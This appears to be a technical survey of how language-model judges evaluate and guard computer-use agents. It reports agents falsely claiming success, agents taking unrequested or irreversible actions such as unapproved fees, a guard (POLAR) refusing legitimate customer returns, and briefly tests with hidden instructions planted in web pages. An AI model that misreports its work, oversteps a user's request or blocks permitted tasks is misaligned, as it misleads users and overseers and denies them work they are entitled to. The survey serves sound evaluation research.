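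Judges also have trouble recognising wasted actions in runs that succeed. Annotators rated how efficient each successful run was, and the best judge on this measure, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 71.4%. Giving every run the same rating would score 50%.

Changing how the judges were run helped only a little. Extra thinking raised accuracy by 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, and a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by about one point. The judges tend to fail on the same runs. The researchers also note that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs, but a pool with one judge that accepts everything and one that rejects everything would reach 100%.

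### Does the judge follow the text or the screen?

Sun and colleagues argue that judges accept false successes because they rely on the agent's text more than on the screenshots. To test this, they removed or changed one part of the input at a time and ran the judges again. Twelve judges took part in these tests:

| Change to the input (2026) | Average accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
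| No reasoning or actions | Fell by 7.2 points | 22.7% |
| No reasoning, but all actions kept | Fell by 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Fewer screenshots, or a different selection | Changed by less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No red circle showing where the agent clicked | No loss | 5–7% |

For comparison, rerunning the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its answers, changed 6–9% of verdicts. Varying the number of final screenshots from 1 to 16 changed accuracy by only two or three points, in no consistent direction.

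The text clearly matters, but the experiment doesn't fully support the researchers' explanation. They removed all of the text in one test, but never all of the screenshots. The text covers the whole run, while the screenshots usually show only the last five states. In a 40-step run, a judge without the text has almost no information about the first 35 steps, so its accuracy would fall even if it gave the agent's claims no weight. Accuracy fell several times more on the web, where the text records what the agent typed.

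Removing only the agent's reasoning is a better test, because most of the false claims are there. If those claims were the main problem, judges should catch more failures without them. Overall accuracy fell, so the reasoning was useful on balance. But the judges may still have caught more failures, if the number of successes they wrongly rejected rose by even more.

A more direct test would keep the screenshots and actions fixed and change only the agent's closing claim, for example from "I applied the filter" to "I could not apply the filter". A change in the judge's verdict would then show that the claim itself influenced it.

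The explanation is still plausible. In the filter and grid examples, the judge repeated the agent's false statements almost word for word. On OSReward-Hard, judges had the most trouble with failures they could detect only by reading the screen, and less with poor planning, which is visible in the text.

### What OS-Shepherd changed

Sun and colleagues then trained two judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, to be harder to fool. They had several strong models judge a large collection of runs and kept only the runs on which nearly all the models agreed. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on the resulting set of about 96,600 examples, each with a written explanation.

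The next stage used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same case. It focused on about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes, that the fine-tuned model misjudged by default but sometimes judged correctly over repeated attempts. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for an answer in the wrong format.

| Judge (2026) | All failures accepted | Hard failures accepted | All successes rejected | Hard successes rejected |
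|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.1% | 85.9% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0% | 42.4% | 13.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 25.5% | 63.1% | 7.6% | 16.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 13.8% | 39.9% | 15.0% | 31.4% |

Training cut the smaller model's false-success rate by about two-thirds, but much of the change came from making it stricter. On hard runs, the share of failures it accepted fell by 43.5 percentage points, while the share of successes it rejected rose by 31.4 points. The researchers say that the reinforcement-learning stage changed which mistakes the model made more than how many it made. The larger model, with about four times as many parameters, was hardly better.

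OS-Shepherd-9B's clearest advantage is its cost. Judging the whole benchmark with it costs about $1.36, compared with $45 for GPT-5.5 and $86 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The training labels may limit further gains from this method. When all the strong judges accept the same false success, the agreement filter keeps it as an example of a successful run, and OS-Shepherd learns to make the same mistake.

Wan and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd-9B on the whole-run labels of CUAStepBench. The scores of their independent human expert imply that the benchmark has about 145 successes and 133 failures, which allows a rough count of each judge's mistakes:

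| Judge (2026) | F1 | Failures accepted (of 133) | Successes rejected (of 145) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 82.2% | 30 | 23 | 81% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 77.9% | 15 | 43 | 79% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 54 | 28 | 71% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 68.4% | 32 | 53 | 69% |
| Approving everything | 68.6% | 133 | 0 | 52% |

OS-Shepherd-9B accepted only about 32 of the 133 failures, nearly as few as the human expert did, and its accuracy is close to SeekJudge-9B's. It would be the better of the two small judges for a developer who mainly wants to avoid false successes, although its F1 is no better than approving every run would achieve. It also rejected more than a third of the successes, which supports the finding that OS-Shepherd is strict.

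### When more screenshots make the verdict worse

Wan and colleagues found that showing the judge more of the run can make its verdicts worse. They took 123 CUAStepBench runs whose outcome is clear from a single screenshot, and asked CUAJudge, running on Qwen3-VL-8B, to judge each run from that screenshot plus other images.

Adding other screenshots from the same run lowered F1 from 68% to 61% and precision from 56% to 45%. When the added images were noise that took up the same amount of the model's input, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose. The drop therefore came from the other screenshots interfering with the model's use of the decisive one, not from the longer input.

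The extra screenshots also made the judge more lenient. The published figures imply that its recall rose from roughly 87% to 95%, and that it accepted about 115 failures for every 100 real successes, up from about 70. A run contains many screenshots of steps that went well, and these may have outweighed the one that showed the failure.

This seems to conflict with OSReward, where the number of screenshots made little difference. But Wan and colleagues always included the decisive screenshot, so extra ones could only distract the judge. In OSReward, extra screenshots could also supply missing evidence, which may have offset the distraction. The padding experiment also used only one fairly weak model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepted 40% of the failed runs in OSReward. Stronger judges may be less easily distracted.

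### Comparing the screen before and after an action

Another remedy is to show the judge only the screenshots from before and after each action and ask what changed. If the results page looks the same after the agent tries to apply a filter, the filter probably isn't active, and the judge can use that to check the agent's claim that it applied the filter.

SeekJudge's Condense role does this when it describes each change. Wan and colleagues tested how much these descriptions help by removing parts of the version that uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash:

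| What SeekJudge could use (2026) | F1 on whole runs |
|---|---|
| Names of the elements clicked | 67.1% |
| Names of the elements clicked, and descriptions of changes | 72.6% |
| Both, plus questions about individual screenshots | 74.9% |

When the judge was given only the names of the clicked elements, it did no better than approving every action. Adding descriptions of what changed gave a moderate improvement of 5.5 points, more than twice the gain from adding the questions afterwards.

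Comparing the screens before and after an action can show that it had no effect, but can miss other failures. When the agent picked the wrong product in the grid, the page changed just as it would have for the right one. When it put the cereal in the cart, the cart changed as intended, but the task failed because no purchase followed. Bu and colleagues' action critic has the same limitation because it checks only whether an action did what the agent intended.

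Pages also change on their own. An advertisement rotates, a clock advances or a message arrives, and a judge that checks for any difference may mistake one of these changes for the effect of a click. The judge has to check for the specific change that the action should have produced.

### Looking for more evidence

A judge can also choose what further evidence to examine. SeekJudge does this by generating questions about individual screenshots, though the table above suggests that these questions add only 2.3 points of F1 on whole runs. Codex investigates much further. With GPT-5.5, it accepted about half as many failed CUAStepBench runs as the human expert did, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones and was far more expensive than the other judges.

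Extra evidence is probably most useful for long runs. Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's rule-based checks. Beyond 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed runs that the judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%. Their explanation is that the last five screenshots often can't confirm everything a long task required. However, some of the accepted runs that were counted as failures may have succeeded, because rule-based checks sometimes reject good work.

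If the screenshots don't show whether an action worked, the judge needs other evidence. Wan and colleagues describe two systems, ProRe and VAGEN, that probe the live environment after the agent has finished. For example, a judge could check the order history for a purchase or open a document to see whether it contains the agent's changes. The judge would then rely much less on the agent's claims.

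Probing works best for results that persist, such as orders and saved files. A temporary result, such as a search filter, may disappear when the judge reloads the page, so a missing filter doesn't prove that the agent failed to apply one. Probing can also change what the judge is inspecting. Opening an unread email, for example, usually marks it as read.

Each environment must also stay available until the judge has finished, which adds time and cost during large-scale training. The method usually can't be used on stored runs because, as Sun and colleagues point out, they have no live environment left to inspect.

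When neither the record nor a probe shows whether an action worked, a judge could decline to give a verdict, much as the agreement filter behind OS-Shepherd dropped about 15% of the runs. "Unclear" won't satisfy a user who wants to know whether an order went through, but it is better than a false confirmation.

### When a correct action changes nothing on the screen

Stricter judges more often make the opposite mistake of rejecting runs that succeeded. Sun and colleagues call one version "ambiguous completion", where the final screen didn't visibly confirm the agent's success. Judges also wrongly rejected runs because the agent took an unexpected route or made a harmless detour.

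Many correct actions leave no visible trace. Copying text to the clipboard usually doesn't change the page. On Ubuntu, the command that copies a file normally prints nothing when it works. A shop may accept a return and confirm it only by email. A screenshot can also miss a change that appears a second later.

Whether an unchanged screen is evidence of failure therefore depends on the action. "git status" always prints something when it runs successfully, so the lack of output in the OSReward example was good evidence that the agent hadn't run it. A lack of output after a copy command would mean very little, because copy commands normally print nothing when they succeed. A judge needs to know what each action normally shows when it works, and to look for evidence elsewhere if the action normally shows nothing.

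A judge's mistake can do more harm than producing a bad score. If the judge wrongly marks an agent's click on "Place order" as having no effect, the agent may click again, and the customer may receive two lamps.

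## Side effects and irreversible actions

A checklist can list the actions a task requires, but not every side effect the agent should avoid. A customer who asks an agent to return a lamp won't think to tell it not to change the delivery address or sign them up for the shop's mailing list. If the agent returns the lamp and also signs the customer up, it still gets a perfect score on the checklist.

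Side effects can also be harder to see than a lack of progress. When an agent clicks an inactive button, the unchanged page usually shows that nothing happened. But an unwanted change may be in an account setting that the agent never reopens, or in the inbox of someone who received a message, so comparing the screens before and after the action won't reveal it. A judge can sometimes infer the change from the list of actions, since a click on "Send" suggests that a message went out, but the judge must also notice that the user never asked for it.

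Side effects and irreversible actions overlap but are different problems. A payment that the user requested may be irreversible without being a side effect. An extra lamp in the cart is a side effect, but the agent can remove it. A non-refundable courier fee that nobody approved is both. A judge needs information about what the user wanted, to recognise side effects, and about how the website will behave, to recognise irreversible actions.

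### Alarms that are nearly all false

For every run in AgentRewardBench, expert labellers answered the question "Did the agent perform unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects?" Lù and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user asked for one item. The question covers actions that could cause side effects, so a "yes" doesn't prove that any harm occurred.

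The judges answered the same question, and their precision was very low. GPT-4o-mini's precision was between 6.5% and 7.2%, depending on what it received besides the agent's actions and reasoning, so about 93 of every 100 of its alarms were false. Its recall varied much more, from 31.9% to 76.4%.

Whether these alarms are better than chance depends on how many runs really had the problem. The published recall figures imply 72 of the 1,106 test runs: 28 on VisualWebArena, 21 on WebArena, 18 on WorkArena++, 3 on AssistantBench and 2 on WorkArena. This count is an inference, but every judge's recall fits it. It gives a base rate of 6.5%, so a judge that flagged runs at random would have a precision of about 6.5%. The last two columns compare each judge with random flagging:

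| Judge and extra input (2025) | Precision | Recall | Runs flagged (of 1,106) | Side effects found (of 72) | Found by flagging as many runs at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 7.2% | 76.4% | about 760 | 55 | 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini, final accessibility tree | 7.2% | 70.8% | about 710 | 51 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini, final screenshot | 6.6% | 31.9% | about 350 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini, both | 6.5% | 31.9% | about 350 | 23 | 23 |
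| GPT-4o, final accessibility tree | 7.7% | 91.7% | about 860 | 66 | 56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, final screenshot | 14.1% | 44.4% | about 230 | 32 | 15 |

With a screenshot, GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance. Without one, it found about five more cases than random flagging would, which could easily be luck. GPT-4o missed only 6 of the 72 cases, but it did so by flagging more than three-quarters of all runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest precision of any judge tested and found about twice as many cases as random flagging would, but it missed 40 of the 72.

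The wording of the question may explain many of the false alarms. Failed runs contain a lot of unnecessary actions, and a judge that takes "could lead to" literally can flag almost any of them. The experts could discuss unclear cases, while the judges had only the one-sentence question. Lù and colleagues measured agreement between annotators only for success, so the experts' side-effect labels may be unreliable too. A clearer question, such as "Did the agent change anything that the user did not ask it to change?", might give better results with the same models.

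### A separate search for side effects

The Universal Verifier writes its rubric before it reads the run, so the rubric can't cover every unwanted action. Rosset and colleagues therefore added one more model call after the judge has scored the rubric. In this call, the judge looks for actions that the user didn't request, that had a material effect and that weren't already penalised under the rubric.

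In one of their examples, a user asked the agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, using the product pages. The agent added the sensor to a shopping cart. No criterion in the rubric covered this, but the extra step detected it.

A side effect nearly always makes the outcome a failure. It also lowers the process score, with more serious effects lowering it further, and the judge can add a criterion to the rubric to do this. Suppose the agent returned the lamp and earned all 10 points but paid an unapproved courier fee. If the judge adds a criterion worth 2 points and gives the agent none of them, the process score falls to 10/12, or 0.83. If the criterion is worth 5 points, the score falls to 10/15, or 0.67. These weights are invented, but they show that the judge's opinion of how serious the fee is can decide whether the run passes the 0.8 threshold for a good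 process.

Rosset and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of this step separately. Their annotators graded the process and the outcome but did not label side effects. The judge's high overall agreement with people doesn't show that this step is accurate, because runs can fail for many other reasons.

The judge also reported very few side effects, between 0.002 and 0.020 per run across three benchmarks and two agents, Fara-7B and GPT-5. That is roughly 24 in about 2,960 runs, or less than 1%, compared with 6.5% in AgentRewardBench. Some of the difference must come from the definitions, since the Universal Verifier counts only lasting changes and puts unauthorised substitutions in another category. The tasks and agents also differ. But the judge may also have missed many side effects, which can't be checked without human labels. At a rate of 1%, the 140 runs in the researchers' internal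 test set would contain only one or two examples, too few to measure recall.

### Asking the user before an action

To prevent an irreversible mistake, a guard has to check each action before the agent takes it.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a guard of this kind in an open-source interface for supervising agents. It has two stages. First, the developer assigns each type of action to one of three classes:

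- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The agent must ask the user.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A language model looks at the particular action and decides whether the agent must ask.
- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling. The agent goes ahead.

The first stage is predictable and uses little compute, and it means the language model doesn't have to check every scroll. But it can't distinguish a click on "Next page" from a click on "Place order", so the language model has to decide the hard cases.

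The researchers tested the whole system on 24 adversarial scenarios. Some directly asked the agent to do something risky, such as reading private security keys. Others used fake browser updates or web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. These scenarios test several protections at once, including isolated containers and a separate browser, so they don't show how often the guard alone misses a risk. There are also too few of them to establish a low failure rate, since even a system that passed all 24 could fail on up to about 12% of similar attacks, using a 95% confidence limit. The scenarios also don't test ordinary mistakes, such as when the agent misunderstands the user and clicks the wrong button.

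A study with 12 users gives some idea of when people want an agent to ask for approval. Participants supported approval for payments, emails and subscriptions, but six thought it was unnecessary for adding an item to a cart because the risk was low. Two wanted more requests than necessary, to be sure that the agent never made an important decision alone. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after they had asked for the change. Four wanted an option besides approving or rejecting the action.

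How a judge should treat an unrequested item in a shopping cart depends on the judge's purpose. The Universal Verifier can fail a run because of such an item, which makes sense when grading the agent's work. But half of these users didn't want a guard to interrupt them about it, which is reasonable because they could remove the item before paying.

### Predicting the risk of a click

To measure how many risky actions a guard misses, researchers need actions with known risk levels. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected 4,939 labelled actions from 193 real websites. Annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that change something, and sorted them into three levels:

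| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Trivial effects that the user can undo immediately | Following a link, typing a review without posting it |
| LOW | Minor, reversible effects on this user only | Adding an item to a cart, logging out |
| HIGH | Significant or irreversible effects, or effects on other people | Sending an email, deleting an account, booking a test drive |

Annotators carried out an action only when they couldn't determine its risk any other way, because they didn't want to cause the harm they were studying. Some labels are therefore informed predictions of what a button does, though three reviewers checked them.

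The guard receives the page, the proposed action and the definitions of the risk levels. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested frontier models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. They report that these models chose the right level less than 60% of the time and recognised less than 60% of the HIGH-risk actions, the most serious kind.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on part of the data raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and its recall for HIGH-risk actions from 20% to 76%, according to the abstract. The introduction gives the final recall as "over 80%". The trained model therefore still missed about a fifth to a quarter of the HIGH-risk actions. At 76% recall, if an agent took three such actions, the model would miss at least one 56% of the time, assuming independent errors. The researchers consider even 95% recall too low for financial transactions and legal commitments, because 1 in 20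 risky actions would get through.

Users can choose whether the guard stops the agent at LOW or only at HIGH. A guard that stops at LOW will still catch a payment it mislabels as LOW, but it will also interrupt the user for every item added to a cart, which half of the Magentic-UI participants considered unnecessary.

In normal browsing, a larger share of the guard's alarms would probably be false. About 22% of the labelled actions are HIGH-risk because the annotators were looking for actions that change something, whereas an agent spends much of its time scrolling, searching and following links. Zheng and colleagues also found weaker performance on websites from subject areas absent from the training data, and general browsing includes many such sites.

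WebGuard labels actions by their consequences, and the guard doesn't see the user's instruction. It should therefore give "Place order" the same label whether the user asked for the order or the agent misunderstood a request to compare prices. This is enough for deciding when to ask the user, who knows what they requested, but not for detecting side effects automatically. The fine-tuned models also give a label without a reason, so the user has to work out what the agent is about to do from the page and the proposed action.

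### Checking whether there is a way back

Some critics look specifically for actions the agent should reconsider before taking them. InferAct (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) uses a language model to reason about the intent behind an action before the agent takes it. POLAR (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one.

POLAR relies on a table that a person has written for each domain. The table lists how the agent can reverse each action, whether the reversal has conditions and what it would cost. Each reversal gets a score from 0 to 1. A full reversal scores close to 1, while an action with no reversal, or with an effect outside the system, scores 0. If the agent can only make up for an action at some loss, the score is

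confidence in the table entry × (1 − loss).

For example, a step with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 for a small cancellation fee scores 0.81. A loss of 0.3 would reduce the score to 0.63. A sequence gets the score of its worst step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

The researchers tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agents in these tasks act through tool calls, structured commands such as "cancel reservation" followed by a booking number. Guarding them is much easier than guarding agents that use a screen, because the command names the action and the guard can read the current state from a database. When an agent on a website clicks a button marked "Confirm", the guard must first work out what the button confirms, and nobody could write a table like POLAR's for every button on the web.

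Kang and colleagues tested six agents without a guard, with POLAR, with a critic adapted from InferAct, and with another method based on undoing actions. The average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of agent and domain with POLAR, and in 9 with the InferAct critic, which used GPT-4o-mini, though many of these differences are within the margin of error. POLAR worked best for the weaker agents on airline tasks, where it raised the reward of four agents by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

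In the shop, POLAR lowered the reward of five of the six agents. GPT-OSS-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For this agent, POLAR most often blocked returns of delivered items, followed by exchanges. The table lists both actions as having external effects, so POLAR refuses them automatically. A customer who asked to return a lamp would be refused because a return is hard to reverse.

The gains on airline tasks may also have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B, the researchers removed every kind of reversal except exact ones. The airline table contains no exact reversals, so this version blocked nearly every change the agent proposed. It still raised the reward by 0.087, about as much as the full version (0.080).

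None of these results includes a missed-risk rate. The researchers recorded 1,745 blocked decisions, but nobody labelled which would have caused harm or which the user had authorised. Task reward doesn't separate these cases, because a guard can raise it by preventing a mistake and lower it by blocking a legitimate request.

### How often should an agent ask?

Suppose a question costs $0.20 of the user's time and an irreversible mistake costs $50. If the user would always spot the mistake when asked, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a mistake is above 0.4% (0.20 / 50). At that threshold, 249 of every 250 questions would be unnecessary. A guard with 7% precision could therefore be acceptable if it catches most mistakes in time.

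The next table applies the same costs to 10,000 actions, of which 100 are irreversible mistakes. The two recall figures are WebGuard's 76% and the 95% that it describes as too low. The other figures are invented.

| Guard | Correct actions it questions | Questions asked | Mistakes missed | Cost of questions | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 100 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
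| 76% recall | 5% | 571 | 24 | $114 | $1,200 | $1,314 |
| 95% recall | 20% | 2,075 | 5 | $415 | $250 | $665 |
| Asks about everything | 100% | 10,000 | 0 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

The guard with 95% recall prompts the user more than three times as often as the one with 76% recall, but its overall loss is about half as large. Prompting the user about every action is worse than using either guard, even if the user reads every prompt carefully.

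Users won't read every question carefully. Someone who has approved twenty harmless actions in a row may approve the next one without looking. Suppose the more sensitive guard's 2,075 questions make the user careless enough to approve one in five of the mistakes it catches. Another 19 mistakes then get through, and the total cost rises from $665 to $1,615, which is more than the $1,314 for the less sensitive guard if its user still reads every question. The more sensitive guard loses its advantage once the user approves about 14% of the mistakes it catches. None of the studies discussed here measured how often users approve a harmful action by accident, so developers don't know whether their users stay below that rate.

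The right threshold also depends on how serious the mistake would be. At the same cost per question, an agent should ask about a possible $5 mistake only if its probability is above 4%, but about a possible $5,000 mistake if it is above 0.004%. No judge tested here can estimate probabilities that small, so it makes sense to ask before every large payment, account deletion or similar action, unless the user has already approved that specific action. Rosset and colleagues count stopping at a payment the user has clearly authorised as a failure. An agent can usually add an item to a shopping cart without asking and let the user check the cart before paying.

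## Using judges to choose actions during search

A judge can also guide an agent while it works. The agent proposes several options, the judge scores them, and a search procedure uses the scores to pick the next action. Researchers then count how many more tasks the agent completes. This test is closer to real use than comparing the judge with human labels, but the result depends on the whole search, not just the judge.

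### Three ways to search

The simplest procedure is best-of-N over the next action:

```
at each step:
    the agent proposes N actions for the current page
    the judge scores each action
    the agent carries out the action with the highest score
```

The agent carries out one action per step and never goes back. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studies this procedure with an ordinary language model as the judge. It also mentions a variant, CATTS, that samples more actions when the agent is uncertain.

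Tree search lets the agent try an action, look at the result and return to an earlier page:

```
put the start page on a list
until the budget runs out or the judge scores a page as complete:
    take the page with the highest score off the list and return to it
    for each action the agent proposes there:
        carry out the action and let the judge score the new page
        add the new page to the list
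        return to the earlier page
follow the path to the page with the highest score
```

Most later work on web agents builds on the search method in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024). The agent tried up to five actions per page and looked up to five actions ahead, with a budget of 20 for each search. The judge was a prompted model that saw the task, the screenshots, the earlier actions and the page's URL. It estimated how likely the page was to be the goal, and each score was the average of 20 of its answers.

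To return to an earlier page, this agent resets the whole website and repeats the actions that led there. This is slow on a test site and impossible on a real shopping site. Kim and colleagues estimate that tree search with GPT-4o costs about $14,000 for WebArena's 812 tasks, or $17 per task.

*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores repeatedly from promising actions and averages their results. An agent trained on the restaurant site OpenTable succeeded there 81.7% of the time without search and 95.4% with it. Search raised the success rate of an agent with less training from about 67% to 84.3%. These figures don't show how much of the gain from search came from the judge.

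The third procedure replaces the trial actions with predictions:

```
at each step:
    the agent proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones
    for each remaining action:
        a model predicts what the action will change
        the judge scores the predicted result
    the agent carries out only the action with the highest score
```

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, which judges the predicted results of actions before the agent clicks on anything, so the agent has nothing to undo. GPT-4o rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages the ratings over several predictions.

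They compared the procedures using GPT-4o as the agent and judge:

| Procedure | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100) | Mind2Web-Live (104) | Seconds per task on VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% | 68–88 |
| Tree search | 26.2% | – | – | 749–972 |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predictions | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 179–234 |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B predictions | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% | – |
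| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B predictions | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% | – |

Tree search has no results on the last two benchmarks because they use real websites. On VisualWebArena, it completed about six more tasks than WebDreamer, which could be luck, and took more than four times as long. WebDreamer's gain over no search isn't conclusive on any single benchmark either. But across all three, WebDreamer completed about 118 of 437 tasks, compared with 88 without search, a difference that would be unlikely by chance.

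Gu and colleagues trained Dreamer-7B, a small prediction model, on 3.1 million web interactions. To produce this data, a program clicked and typed on web pages more or less at random, and a larger model described what changed. Dreamer-7B was nearly as useful as GPT-4o.

Predicting two or three actions ahead worked less well than predicting one. The model tended to generate convenient next actions that weren't available on the page it had just predicted. This made every option look promising, so the judge had trouble distinguishing between them.

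### Web-Shepherd's results on WebArena-lite

Kim and colleagues used Web-Shepherd, their trained judge, for best-of-N with five candidates per step. They ran it on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites, with corrected rule-based checks. The table gives success rates, with the implied number of tasks in brackets:

| Judge (2025) | GPT-4o-mini agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
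| No search | 23.64% (39) | 31.52% (52) |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.75% (26) | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.24% (40) | 26.67% (44) |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | 32.12% (53) | 36.97% (61) |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 34.55% (57) | 39.39% (65) |

According to the paper's table, using Web-Shepherd as the judge during search gains 10.9 points over no search. Its lead over GPT-4o-mini as the judge is 10.3 points if GPT-4o-mini has a checklist and 18.8 points if it doesn't. The paper's abstract instead gives 10.9 points as the lead over GPT-4o-mini. The researchers estimate that Web-Shepherd costs about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini, but the agent still has to generate five actions per step instead of one.

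The stronger GPT-4o agent gained 7.9 points, or 13 tasks, but this gain is less certain and was uneven across sites. The agent went from 6 to 10 completed tasks out of 21 on the Reddit-style forum, but dropped from 18 to 15 out of 32 on GitLab, a site for software projects. GPT-4o-mini was a poor judge for this agent, which completed eight fewer tasks with it.

The Web-Shepherd paper also tests using the judge's written feedback to revise actions. If an action scored lower than the one before, the agent read the feedback and rewrote the action. This raised the GPT-4o-mini agent's success rate to 27.88% with the 8B judge and 26.67% with the 3B judge. Those are gains of seven and five tasks, too few to be confident that revision helps. The gains may be small partly because only a lower score triggers revision, and a click that does nothing can leave the checklist score unchanged.

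### WebOperator

WebOperator, which Dihan and colleagues presented in December 2025, combines tree search with safeguards for real websites. Its judge is GPT-4o, prompted to write a checklist and score actions with Web-Shepherd's formula. It scores each action before the agent carries it out, unlike the judge in Koh and colleagues' tree search.

The agent proposes up to three actions per page, each from a different version of the prompt. If two proposals are the same, WebOperator adds their scores, so the choice is partly a vote. In the example of the lamp and the kettle, the judge gave "tick the lamp" 0.50 and "Select all" 0.43. If the agent proposes "Select all" twice, its combined score is 0.86, and the search picks it over "tick the lamp".

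WebOperator puts off actions that might change something permanently, such as most button clicks, until it has tried the safe ones. Buttons with labels such as "search" or "back" count as safe. So does everything the agent does while logged out, which seems risky because many shops let customers order as guests. About 37% of the actions the rule flagged did change something, but that figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the rule missed.

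If the network traffic confirms a permanent change, WebOperator discards all earlier pages from the search and restarts from the current one. For example, the old order page may no longer be accurate after the lamp's return has gone through.

In other cases, it goes back by looking for the nearest page that it can reopen by URL and that looks the same after a refresh. It opens that page in a second tab and repeats any remaining actions, such as scrolling or filling in a form. Before each action, it checks that the relevant button or field is still there and that its surroundings haven't changed. If something doesn't match, it closes the tab and tries a different option. About 40% of successful tasks involved going back at least once.

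WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' method and 37.2% for WebPilot, another tree-search agent. All three used GPT-4o, but the comparison is less fair than Dihan and colleagues suggest because they took the other results from earlier papers, which used different agents and search budgets. WebOperator can also look up examples from earlier runs on the same WebArena sites.

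They tested the components by adding them one at a time on 155 tasks from WebArena-lite:

| Component added | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None: one proposed action per step | 47.7% | 74 |
| Offer only the types of action possible on the page | 49.0% | 76 |
| Reject invalid actions | 53.6% | 83 |
| Propose several actions | 52.9% | 82 |
| Merge identical actions | 54.2% | 84 |
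| Vary the prompt | 54.8% | 85 |
| Basic tree search | 51.6% | 80 |
| Handle permanent changes, reopen pages by address | 51.6% | 80 |
| Rules for when to take each type of action | 58.7% | 91 |
| Test the way back in a second tab | 60.0% | 93 |

Nine of the 19 extra tasks came from filtering out bad actions, before a judge had anything to choose between. The agent completed one task fewer when it began to propose several actions, which is presumably when the judge began to choose. Basic tree search lowered the total by another five. The largest single gain, 11 tasks, came from the rules about when to take safe, permanent and finishing actions.

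The judge may have helped with those 11 tasks, because its scores still rank the actions of each type. But none of these tests replaces the judge or removes its scores, so the judge's share of the gain is unknown.

### GUI-PRA

In *GUI-PRA*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a prompted judge for phone agents by changing its input. The agent proposes eight candidates, and the judge scores each from 0 to 10. Once a run is longer than five steps, the judge keeps the recent steps it considers relevant and summarizes the earlier ones in one sentence.

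The judge can use two tools to check the interface. One labels everything on the screen, and the other finds a particular item, such as the "Save" button. Both run on the screen as it is before the next action, so they can help reveal that the previous tap did nothing, but they can't show what the next one will do.

The table shows success rates on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in Android apps:

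| Agent | Judge (2025) | No judge | Standard judge | GUI-PRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | InternVL3-78B | 6.0% | 9.5% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.6% | 19.0% | 21.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.9% | 18.1% | 18.1% |

A judge clearly helped these agents, but the evidence for GUI-PRA's additions is mixed. The Qwen agent completed only two or three more tasks with them than with a standard judge, and there was no gain with models from different families. The difference was larger on MobileMiniWoB++, a set of 92 short tasks, where the Qwen agent completed 53 with GUI-PRA and 44 with the standard judge.

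The standard judge also had a worse prompt. The prompt gave the scoring range as 0 to 100 in one place and 0 to 10 in another, and it lacked GUI-PRA's detailed scoring guide and penalties for repetition. Some of the difference may come from the prompt rather than the history and the tools.

Removing the history selection lowered the Qwen agent's success rate to 17.2%, and on tasks of medium difficulty from 9.7% to zero. The drop on medium tasks, which Xiong and colleagues call a catastrophic collapse, amounts to only three or four of about 36 tasks.

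In every row, the judge is also about ten times as large as the agent. Its instructions are to work out the best action for itself and compare the candidates with that, so the large model is doing part of the agent's task. The published comparison doesn't include the large model working alone, which might have done better still.

### How much of the gain comes from the judge?

An agent that searches gets more proposed actions to choose from, chances to try again, and sometimes a filter that removes impossible actions. To isolate the judge's contribution, researchers would have to keep all of these and replace the judge's choice with a random one.

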